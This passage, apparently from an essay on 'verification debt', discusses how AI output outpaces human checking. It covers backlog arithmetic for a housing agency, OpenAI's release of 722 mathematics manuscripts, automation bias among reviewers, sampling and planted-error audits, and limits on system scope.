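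Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu offer an economic explanation for why organisations accept such risks. According to Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, their model starts from the observation that AI makes work cheap to produce but not equally cheap to check. Competition then pushes firms to use output before people have fully checked it. They call this a "Trojan horse" problem, because unverified work enters the economy and others treat it as reliable. Catalini expects the profits to go to companies that understand these risks well enough to underwrite them. That would help only where someone can hold the company responsible, which may be difficult for a tenant whose income was wrongly calculated.

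### How fast the debt grows

If conclusions arrive at rate g and people check them at rate v, the backlog of unchecked conclusions grows by g − v per unit of time. The housing agency decides 20,000 claims a year, or 80 per working day. If the software draws five conclusions about each claim, g is 400 a day. If the staff can check 300 a day, the backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 25,000 after a year of 250 working days. By then, anyone who checks the conclusions in order is about 83 working days, or roughly four months, behind.

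A backlog becomes debt only if the agency acts on conclusions before they are checked. If the agency holds each decision until the checks are complete, tenants wait four months for an answer, but no decision rests on an unchecked figure. If it decides at once and checks later, tenants get quick answers, some of them wrong, and the debt is 25,000 checks. The agency can avoid both the wait and the debt only by checking faster, which depends on how much reviewers can handle, or by having the software draw fewer conclusions that need a check.

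This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that finding an error creates no further work. In practice, someone must also re-examine whatever relied on the wrong conclusion. Suppose 2% of the checked conclusions are wrong, 25 others rely on each wrong one, and re-examining each of those takes as long as a first check. On average, each check then creates half a check of extra work (0.02 × 25). The staff get through only 200 new conclusions a day instead of 300, and the backlog grows by 200 a day, twice as fast as before. This extra work is the interest on the debt, and it increases the longer an error goes unnoticed, because more conclusions come to depend on the error.

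The number of dependent conclusions can rise quickly. If each conclusion supports three more, 120 conclusions depend on the first after four levels (3 + 9 + 27 + 81), and 363 after five. An agency that catches an error in the first conclusion immediately has only that conclusion to fix, but after four levels it also has to revisit the 120 that depend on it. Many of these may still be correct. For example, a tenant whose wage slip was misread may be ineligible for some other reason. But the agency can't know which ones are correct without checking them again.

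Real conclusions do not branch so evenly, and many are never used to reach others. The most dangerous are those that many systems reuse, such as conclusions about a person's income, identity or address.

### When several systems agree

An organisation with a large backlog may let one AI system check another and accept whatever they agree on. Catalini and colleagues call this a "tempting shortcut" and warn that systems that share assumptions can reinforce the same error. Celik and Al-Hashimi likewise argue that agreement among AI agents is not independent evidence if the agents rely on the same sources, methods or earlier outputs.

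Programs that share a data source can be wrong together far more often than programs whose errors are independent. Suppose three programs each misjudge a tenant's income in 5% of claims. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.05³ of claims, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose all three take the pay period from the same database field, which is wrong in 4% of claims. Other mistakes bring each program's total to 5%, so testing any one of them gives the same result as before. But all three are now wrong together in at least 4% of claims, or 1 in 25, which is over 300 times as often. Adding a fourth program that reads the same field would barely help.

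The experiment with 27 versions of one program showed that even separately written programs can fail together more often than chance would predict. It helps to ask whether the second system would still have agreed if the first had been wrong. At Amazon, another AI tool that consulted the same outdated wiki would probably have given the same bad advice. The tenant's employer, however, could easily contradict the agency's income figure, so the employer's confirmation would be real evidence that the figure is correct.

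Shared sources are hard to spot when conclusions support each other in a circle. Suppose the agency's fraud model rates a tenant as high-risk because of the income discrepancy, and an income program later treats that rating as a reason to doubt the tenant's wage slips. The two results seem to confirm each other, although both come from a single misread slip. Celik and Al-Hashimi call this pattern a ring and warn that it can also appear in scientific publishing if AI-generated reviews assess AI-generated papers and no expert looks closely at either.

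### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics provides a large real example. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model's training began on 28 August, so it produced more than 18 manuscripts a day on average. Human checking was far slower. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that mathematicians were still digesting the lengthy manuscript OpenAI had announced a month earlier on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

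The manuscripts were at different stages of verification. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company published many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and promised to add more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of manuscripts with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. For these, someone still had to compare the formal statement with the original problem, and by 10 October nobody had confirmed doing so. The other 58% still needed someone to check the proofs themselves. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release.

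OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and one outdated citation. Leech and colleagues regard repairs like these as normal in advanced mathematics.

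The 17 affected manuscripts, about 2% of the 722, are those that readers and OpenAI found in the first few days. Nobody could have read the whole collection closely in that time, so the 2% is not an error rate. The withdrawals are more informative about dependence, because OpenAI withdrew two of the three manuscripts over an error in something they relied on. The collection had verification debt, as Celik and Al-Hashimi define it, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen it, since two manuscripts already used a construction that nobody had adequately checked. OpenAI could withdraw all three together because the links between them were clear.

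王 (2026), in *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*, reports that OpenAI followed the advice of an independent group of mathematicians to publish the papers before people had verified, or even understood, everything in them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, supported the decision because people waste effort when they work on a theorem that already has a proof. Waiting therefore has a drawback, and publishing with a clear warning does not by itself lead people to rely on unchecked results, but it does leave the checking to others. A group of professional mathematicians called the Human Mathematics Association protested that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and the Fields medallist Terence Tao shared its statement. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences to help people understand the major results.

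The larger risk is that other researchers will build on the manuscripts. Some of the manuscripts deal with the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is for computers to solve certain problems even approximately. Computer scientists have published many theorems that begin, in effect, "If the Unique Games Conjecture is true", so readers can see what the theorems depend on. If a researcher drops that condition because of a manuscript that nobody has checked, every later result that cites the theorem will have a hidden dependence on that manuscript.

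### Dependency records and decision gates

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a remedy based on a similar principle. They want researchers to keep a map of how a project's questions, claims, assumptions, sources, tests and outcomes depend on one another. Each entry shows whether a person or an AI system proposed it, when, and who has checked it. A project passes each checkpoint, called a decision gate, once someone has checked everything the next stage relies on or an accountable person has explicitly accepted the remaining debt. People can explore freely between gates.

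For the wage-slip case, the housing agency's record might look like this:

| No. | Entry | Type | Proposed by | Relies on | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wage slip for 1,200 euros | Source | Tenant | – | Caseworker |
| 2 | The slip covers four weeks | Assumption | Software | 1 | Nobody yet |
| 3 | Monthly income is 1,300 euros | Claim | Software | 1, 2 | Nobody yet |
| 4 | Income is above the limit | Claim | Software | 3 | Nobody yet |
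| 5 | Refuse the claim | Outcome | Software | 4 | Gate closed |

A caseworker who wants to open the gate can see that entries 3 and 4 are simple arithmetic and that entry 2 is the one to compare with the slip. If somebody corrects entry 2 after the refusal goes out, reviewers can use the record to find everything that needs another look. Version A, the single large model, would supply only entries 1 and 5 and perhaps some text about its reasoning. Celik and Al-Hashimi say explicitly that their map covers the dependencies people and AI systems have stated, not a language model's internal reasoning.

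A record also helps people decide what to check first. In the tree where each conclusion supports three more, down to four levels below the first, there are 121 conclusions. Pairing each one with every conclusion that rests on it, directly or indirectly, gives 426 pairs. If staff have time for only 13 checks and use them on the top three levels (1 + 3 + 9), they check the supporting conclusion in 345 of those pairs, or 81%. Checking 13 conclusions at random would cover about 11% of the pairs on average. The advantage of starting at the top shrinks if errors are concentrated at the bottom of the tree, or if the conclusions there are the ones that affect people directly.

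Zittrain suggested a balance sheet for intellectual debt, so that people would know where they had used answers nobody could explain. *AI Debt* proposes debt registers and review gates, borrowed from how software teams manage technical debt.

No study has yet shown that the Celik and Al-Hashimi version works. They present it as a set of propositions to test, and suggest comparing ordinary AI-assisted research with research that uses the map. The comparison would measure how many important errors people find, whether corrections reach dependent claims, and how much time the record takes to maintain. They also warn that a polished diagram can make a weak argument look strong, and that "checked by caseworker" may mean the caseworker only glanced at the screen.

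Maintenance may be the harder problem. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that AI agents could draft the entries and links, with human experts correcting omissions and deciding what counts as checked. But each drafted link is another machine conclusion that somebody must verify, so some of the unfinished checking moves into the record. Missing links are particularly troublesome because corrections never reach the conclusions that need them. Ordinary software can log the links automatically in a housing agency with a fixed sequence of steps, but I would be surprised if the map stayed complete for long in open-ended research, where an idea may come from anywhere.

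Gates also do little to reduce epistemological debt. Ginac classes reviews and access controls as safeguards that limit what a poorly understood change can do but don't help anyone understand the system better. For important changes, Ginac recommends that maintainers work out the logic again themselves, which takes considerably longer than approving the change.

### Everyone relies on unchecked premises

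One objection is that people have always relied on things they never verified. A caseworker trusts the employer's payroll department, a biologist trusts the maker of the microscope, and hardly anyone has checked the multiplication tables from first principles. If every unchecked premise counts as debt, all knowledge involves debt and the term is useless.

Celik and Al-Hashimi largely accept this. They write that research never establishes every proposition beyond doubt, and that trying to verify everything would bring it to a halt. They aim only to identify which unresolved conclusions matter for the next important decision. This partly answers the objection, but it makes the amount of debt depend on somebody's judgement about what is important, so two managers could report very different debts for the same backlog.

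The objection also overlooks a difference between old premises and new ones. Millions of people have used the multiplication tables in ways that would have exposed a mistake, even if few of them set out to check. The payroll department's figures go to employees, who complain when they are underpaid. A conclusion that software drew this morning has not been tested in this way, and if other software acts on it within seconds, dozens of further conclusions may depend on it before anyone has had a chance to notice a problem. The need for a check depends on how many independent opportunities an error has had to come to light, so an agency could reasonably use the tax tables without rechecking them but check this morning's reading of a wage slip.

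### Can a good track record replace understanding?

People who think a system can be trusted without an explanation of how it works can point to aspirin. Doctors prescribed it for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and their patients were better off. Zittrain agrees that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for lack of an explanation. If the agency's extraction program has read 30,000 wage slips correctly, a caseworker who cannot explain its neural network has good reason to trust it with the next one.

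The argument holds only if the record consists of checked results. An agency that has issued 30,000 refusals and lost five appeals cannot count the other 29,995 as correct, because many tenants with good grounds never appeal. If one in ten wrongly refused tenants appeals and wins, five lost appeals imply about 50 wrong refusals.

A track record also applies only to cases like those in it. The 30,000 correct readings are weak evidence that the program will correctly read a payslip from a new payroll provider that puts the pay period in a different corner. Someone who understood how the program finds the pay period could foresee trouble with the new form, but someone who had only the record would have to wait for the errors. The record doesn't help trace a fault either, as the engineer with the duplicate charges discovered.

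How far a good track record can replace checking depends on how the agency uses the result. Reading a familiar type of payslip is a frequent, well-defined task, and the agency can test a sample every month with little effort. If the reading affects one decision that a tenant can easily reverse, a good record is probably enough. If the same reading also supports a repayment demand, a fraud check and next year's claim, even a rare error does serious damage, and a caseworker can compare the pay period with the slip in less than a minute before anything else relies on it.

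## How much machine output can human reviewers check?

A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case and works seven hours a day can check 70 cases. The housing agency decides 80 claims per working day, so it needs slightly more than one full-time reviewer to check them all. A national benefits office that decides 10,000 claims a day would need 143 reviewers, not counting cover for holidays. Ten reviewers could check only 700 of those claims.

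An office can always nominally solve this problem by shortening the reviews. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) cites an estimate by Frontex, the EU's border agency, that border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. At that speed, five people could sign off all 10,000 claims. Wagner calls such arrangements "quasi-automation", because a person formally makes the decision but in practice only rubber-stamps the software's.

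Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that human review of automated decisions is futile. If an organisation had enough staff to review every decision well enough to defend it as their own, those staff could have made the decisions themselves. This is true where a proper check means doing the work again, but less convincing where checking is much quicker than deciding, as when a caseworker compares one figure with a wage slip.

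### Sampling

If the benefits office cannot check every claim, it has to choose which 700 to check. Assume that 100 of each day's 10,000 decisions are wrong, and that reviewers recognise every wrong decision they look at.

A random sample of 700 claims will contain about seven of the 100 wrong decisions, and the other 93 or so will take effect. Sampling is much better for measuring the overall error rate than for catching individual errors. In 20 working days the reviewers check 14,000 claims and find about 140 errors, so the office can be fairly confident that the true rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%.

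Rare faults are harder to find this way. If a new type of payslip causes ten wrong decisions a day, each has a 93% chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all ten are left out is 0.93¹⁰, or 48%. After five days, the chance that the sample has missed all 50 is below 3%. But by then 50 people have received a wrong decision, and the reviewers have probably seen only three or four of those decisions and may take them for unrelated mistakes.

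*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) makes similar objections to sampling. Reviewers often find an error only after it has done harm, and people outside the sample get no protection. Small groups are especially exposed. If a group makes 1% of claims, the reviewers will see about 140 of its claims in a month. An error rate of 3% instead of 1% would mean about four errors instead of one or two, a difference that could be due to chance. The office would have to sample that group more heavily to find out.

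The EDPS recommends more checks where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. If the 700 riskiest claims contain 60 of the day's 100 errors, the reviewers can correct 60 instead of seven, all before the letters go out. But they learn almost nothing about the remaining 9,300 claims, including any errors the software made with full confidence. The office could instead check the 500 riskiest claims and a random 200 of the others. If the 500 contain 50 errors, the random 200 will contain about one of the other 50 each day. After a month, the office would have found about 20 errors among the lower-risk claims and could estimate how many its risk score was missing.

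### Do reviewers notice errors?

Reviewers miss some of the wrong decisions they check. One reason is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Green (2022) distinguishes two forms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. People may fail to act because the system gave no warning, or they may follow its advice despite other evidence that it is wrong.

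Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures by hand to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of those they could recognise only by applying the rules in the instructions, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company.

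Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also made fewer unnecessary corrections. Participants who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly, but those who spent longer on the whole task tended to miss fewer errors.

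Every participant saw a suggested figure, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes people would have made without one. Some of the tables were hard. But the catch rate matters to an agency whatever its cause. If the benefits office's reviewers notice only 31% of wrong decisions, they will find about two of the seven in their daily sample, and the office will estimate its error rate at 0.3% instead of 1%. Even 143 reviewers checking every claim would miss 69 of the 100 errors. The catch rate could well be lower in practice, because most of the figures that counted towards the experiment's results were wrong, and the EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when errors are rare.

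An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors. In X-ray security screening, a technique called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they spotted them. The benefits office could plant two wrong decisions among each reviewer's 70 daily cases. After 20 days, its ten reviewers would have seen 400 planted errors, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about five percentage points and adjust the error rate found in the sample for errors the reviewers missed. The planted cases would take up 3% of the reviewers' time, but they would measure the catch rate only for the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant.

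Wrong suggestions from a machine can mislead experts too. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations for antidepressants reduced the accuracy of clinicians' choices most when they came with a simple explanation.

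Organisations can reduce automation bias by changing when or whether people see a system's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public gave their own answer to an identification task before seeing an AI system's advice. The study counted a switch to a wrong answer on the system's advice as automation bias, and found rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in the two samples. It did not test whether people overlook problems that the system fails to mention. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested showing hospital clinicians no prediction when the model was unsure. Withholding those predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, where clinicians wrongly ruled out a condition.

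Experiments may also overstate the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine relied on online workers, who could earn more by working quickly and had no stake in the answer. The four without such evidence all tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that caseworkers who know the rules and care about the result would do better than Beck and colleagues' participants.

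Reviewers can also reject advice that is right. Green reports that American judges often overrode risk scores that recommended release, and were often harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

The share of cases in which reviewers agree with the software is a poor measure of how well they check it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses this share to measure automation bias. According to the EDPS, auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. But a perfect reviewer would agree just as often with a system that is right 95% of the time. Wagner wants reviewers to overrule the machine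 regularly, as a sign that they have real authority. Green replies that a system which needs frequent overruling should be repaired or withdrawn. An organisation can avoid this dispute by planting errors, because it then knows in advance which decisions a reviewer should reject.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

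Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended most on which of the two was better. If people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but if the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns. When the task was to recognise fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine.

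This is a problem for human review because an agency usually buys software that it expects to be more accurate than its staff, and in those conditions giving staff the final say lowered accuracy on average. But review has other purposes besides raising average accuracy. A caseworker may hear about circumstances that were never entered into the software, or prevent a rare mistake that would leave someone homeless, and either would barely change an average across many cases. The law may also require a person to be involved.

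Later work qualifies this result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Where the AI explained its advice, human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the human or AI alone if people also got this feedback (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero) and did worse if they did not (g = −0.31). None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, the housing agency has a problem, because a caseworker who wrongly approves a refusal may never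 learn of the mistake.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, combinations again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is relevant to splitting systems up, but the researchers call this finding exploratory and do not claim that the division of labour caused the improvement. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so the results depend partly on machine output that the researchers did not check.

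Results are better when people and machines judge separately and a formula combines their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the people and the models made different mistakes. But each person still has to reach a full diagnosis, so this arrangement saves no human time.

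### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green finds that all three approaches depend on people being able to correct the software's errors, although most of the evidence suggests people cannot do so reliably.

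The policies may then do harm by making faulty systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that the COMPAS risk score might be inaccurate or biased, but allowed courts to consider it at sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

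Oversight also shifts blame onto lower-level staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed sloppy investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and police leaders had chosen to use it.

Green proposes that agencies justify a system in a written report before they use it. They would have to show that the task suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The public would then review the report, and the agency could not use the system without approval. For the housing agency, suitable evidence might be a trial in which caseworkers alone, the software alone, and caseworkers reviewing the software all decide the same claims. An expert panel would supply the correct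 answers for comparison.

Much of Green's evidence comes from experiments whose participants had little expertise or little at stake, so the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms may be too strong. The proposal still stands, because agencies would only have to test what they now assume. A more serious problem is that caseworkers who decide without software also make mistakes, yet nobody demands the same proof of them. An agency that could not afford the trial could therefore keep a worse manual process. A trial that included caseworkers working without software would at least show whether the manual process was worse.

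Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not make every system acceptable. For example, correcting false matches in police facial recognition does not address the objection that the technology expands surveillance.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much from oversight. The table applies them to the housing agency.

| Mistaken assumption | How it could fail at the housing agency |
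|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | Tenants start sending blurred phone photos instead of scans |
| It will pass unusual cases to a person | It misreads a blurred photo and registers no doubt |
| Its output does not influence human judgement | A caseworker who sees "refuse" looks for reasons to refuse |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | A caseworker signs because the software proposed it |
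| Reviewers have the authority to decide | A caseworker fears blame if a claim they approve turns out to be false |
| People and machines work better together | Caseworkers delay correct decisions and still miss the wrong ones |
| Reviewers have a working way to override | The screen does not let them change the income figure |
| Explanations improve oversight | "Income above the limit" sounds convincing even when the income is wrong |
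| Reviewers can make up for a system's defects | Managers put off repairing the software because caseworkers will catch its mistakes |
| Reviewers know what to do | Nobody has told them when to question a result |
| Reviewers are able to do it | After 60 correct claims, a tired caseworker misses the wrong one |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | A caseworker with a target for closed cases approves everything |

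Several of these assumptions did not hold in Poland. From 2014 to 2019, job centres there used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The system also presented its results in a form that was hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

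Human reviewers may not be able to check a machine's work adequately. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the same operator to check that the machine does it properly. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

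### What a real review requires

Suppose the software has refused a tenant because it took a month's wages for four weeks' pay. A caseworker can correct the refusal only if five conditions hold:

- **Usable evidence:** the caseworker can see the wage slip and what the software made of it.
- **Time:** there is enough of it to compare the two.
- **Competence:** the caseworker knows that the two pay periods give different monthly incomes.
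- **Authority:** the caseworker may disagree with the software without being punished for it.
- **A means of changing the outcome:** the caseworker can correct the figure before the letter goes out, or at least before the refusal does harm.

The refusal stands if any one of these five conditions is missing, however strong the others are. If each condition holds in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five hold in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵).

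*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four similar conditions. The reviewer must be able to make a real difference, know enough about the situation, have enough self-control to stay attentive and act on a decision, and intend to reduce the risk. The last is a useful addition, since a caseworker might meet all five conditions above and still not care. Employers strongly influence what reviewers care about. The EDPS reports a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

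*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that one reviewer cannot do all the oversight. It distinguishes people who correct individual outputs in real time, people who look for patterns over days or weeks and redesign the system, and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. Random sampling is mainly a job for the second group, because it rarely helps a particular tenant but can show that the software needs repair. A caseworker who corrects the same wage-slip error every week needs a way to report it to that group.

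Narrower systems could help with the first three conditions. Version B's separate pay-period field is usable evidence, and comparing it with the slip takes little expertise. Beck and colleagues' participants caught around 80% of errors when making this kind of comparison, but only around 31% when applying rules. The comparison is also quicker. At 45 seconds per check, one reviewer could check 560 pay periods a day, and 18 people could cover all 10,000 of the benefits office's claims. This saving depends on how many results need a human check. If the system produces five results per claim and each takes 45 seconds, the office needs 90 people, which is still fewer than 143 but far more than ten. Someone also has to apply the eligibility rules, where reviewers may miss the most errors.

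Narrowing a system's scope does little to give reviewers the authority to change its output. The Polish advisers whose managers prohibited changes would have been just as powerless if the algorithm had shown them five intermediate results instead of one category. A smaller system may make it easier to build a way to correct the income figure, but managers still decide who may use it and whether to thank or warn caseworkers who use it often.

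## What does limiting a system's scope achieve?

The housing agency can limit which claims its software accepts, which question the software answers, which data and memory it can use, which actions it can take, and how long its permission lasts. Each limit removes a different part of the auditor's task.

### Five kinds of limit

Suppose the agency lets the software handle only tenants with one employer and a payslip from one of the ten most common payroll providers. The auditor no longer has to test pensions, self-employment or handwritten slips. For each kind of decision the agency excludes, the auditor avoids the 30,000 test cases that the 3/n rule requires for a bound of 1 in 10,000. But caseworkers still have to decide the excluded claims, so the agency saves auditing time partly by automating less.

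A system's answers are easier to check when the question is narrower. Two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether a tenant is in genuine hardship, but they hardly ever disagree about whether a payslip covers four weeks or a month.

If the income program cannot read the fraud database, the auditor knows without testing that no fraud rating directly affected an income figure. This limit is less effective if the permitted data can substitute for the forbidden data, as address changes did for job changes in the retrained risk model. Preventing the program from keeping information between claims also helps, because an auditor can then rerun a single claim on its own. If the program keeps information from earlier claims, its answer may depend on the order in which they arrived, and ten claims can arrive in 3,628,800 orders.

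Limits on a system's actions reduce the damage an error can do. If the software may approve claims but never refuse them, no tenant loses help with the rent because the software misread a slip and nobody checked it, and the auditor can concentrate on overpayments. If the agency also caps automatic awards at 900 euros a month, 100 wrong approvals cost it at most 90,000 euros a month. Tenants whose claims go to a caseworker may still suffer if the queue is long.

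Finally, the agency can set the permission to expire after six months, or on the day the income rules change. The auditor then only has to vouch for the system until that date. Without an expiry date, managers may still cite a clean audit years later, when the program, the rules and the payslips have all changed.

How much work a limit saves the auditor depends on how the agency enforces it. If the database rejects the program's requests, the auditor can check one permission setting. If the agency uses a manual to ask staff not to submit claims from self-employed tenants, the auditor has to search the claims to find out whether staff comply.

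### Operating domains

Developers of self-driving vehicles declare an operational design domain, which lists the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they designed the vehicle for. When a vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, perhaps because it starts to snow, it has to hand control to a person or come to a safe stop. The housing agency could likewise declare that its system handles only payslips, and send everything else to caseworkers.

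Limiting a system's scope works only if the software can detect cases outside that scope. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 are outside the scope, and a detector correctly sends 900 of those to caseworkers. It also wrongly sends them 4% of the 19,000 ordinary claims, or 760. The software then decides the remaining 18,240 ordinary claims and 100 outside claims. If it gets one in 1,000 ordinary claims and one in five outside claims wrong, it makes about 18 errors on the first group and 20 on the second. More than half of its errors come from about 0.5% of the claims it decides. An auditor who tested only ordinary claims would miss those 20 errors, so the detector needs an audit as well.

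A program can easily check written conditions, such as whether the tenant has exactly one employer, but other conditions may not occur to anyone. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine, not anything about the patient's body. Such a network may become much less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment, but few people would think to list the lettering on the image as a condition of use.

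Reports from real use can reveal conditions that the developers missed. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) points out that manufacturers and operators in the United States must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The housing agency could similarly record every misread payslip and look for features they share.

### Automating only where audits support it

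An organisation can also use recent audit results to decide what to automate. Payment companies often give each transaction a fraud score, approve low-scoring transactions automatically, send middling ones to analysts and block high-scoring ones. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a method for deciding which scores the software may act on alone.

The company may not learn that an approval was wrong until weeks later, when the customer disputes the payment. Deng proves that past audits and current scores cannot by themselves guarantee anything about today's risk. The same records are possible whether every automatic approval today is correct or every one is fraudulent, perhaps because criminals started using a new trick this morning. A guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how fast the risk can change, which the company must choose before looking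 at the audit errors.

The procedure has seven steps, which the company repeats in each period:

1. Choose transactions for audit at random, say one in ten, including some that the software would approve or block alone.
2. Use only the audits whose results have already arrived.
3. For each possible threshold, take the audits from a time window chosen in advance, and record their number, the errors among them and their average age.
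4. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate and add an allowance for the age of the evidence. The threshold passes if the total does not exceed the company's limit.
5. Use the highest approval threshold and the lowest blocking threshold that pass. If no threshold passes for one of these actions, turn that action off.
6. If the ranges for approval and blocking overlap, turn off automatic blocking.
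7. Send everything else to analysts, and count the audits of automated transactions as part of their workload.

The allowance in step 4 is the assumed rise in risk per period multiplied by the average age of the audits. If the limit is 2%, the allowance is zero and the company tests only one threshold, it needs 149 audits without an error to be 95% confident, which is close to the number given by the 3/n rule. If the allowance is half the limit, it needs 299. If the allowance equals the limit, no number of audits is enough. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so Deng requires stronger evidence for each. With 40 thresholds per action, the minimum of 149 rises to 390 in the first period and keeps rising after that. The company can pool more periods to get more audits, but the extra audits are older. For example, if results take three days to arrive and the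 company pools ten days of audits, their average age is 7.5 days.

One decision record in the study covers a day of online payments. The 6,643 completed audits were 15 days old on average and had found 85 errors, a rate of 1.28%. The upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the software could approve any payment with a score of up to 0.0373. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, for 798 reviews in all. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) turned out to be fraudulent. The calculation made no allowance for the age of the audits. If the risk could have risen by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day since then, the upper bound would have exceeded 2% and this threshold would not have been allowed.

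Deng tested the procedure on three public datasets, again with no allowance for age:

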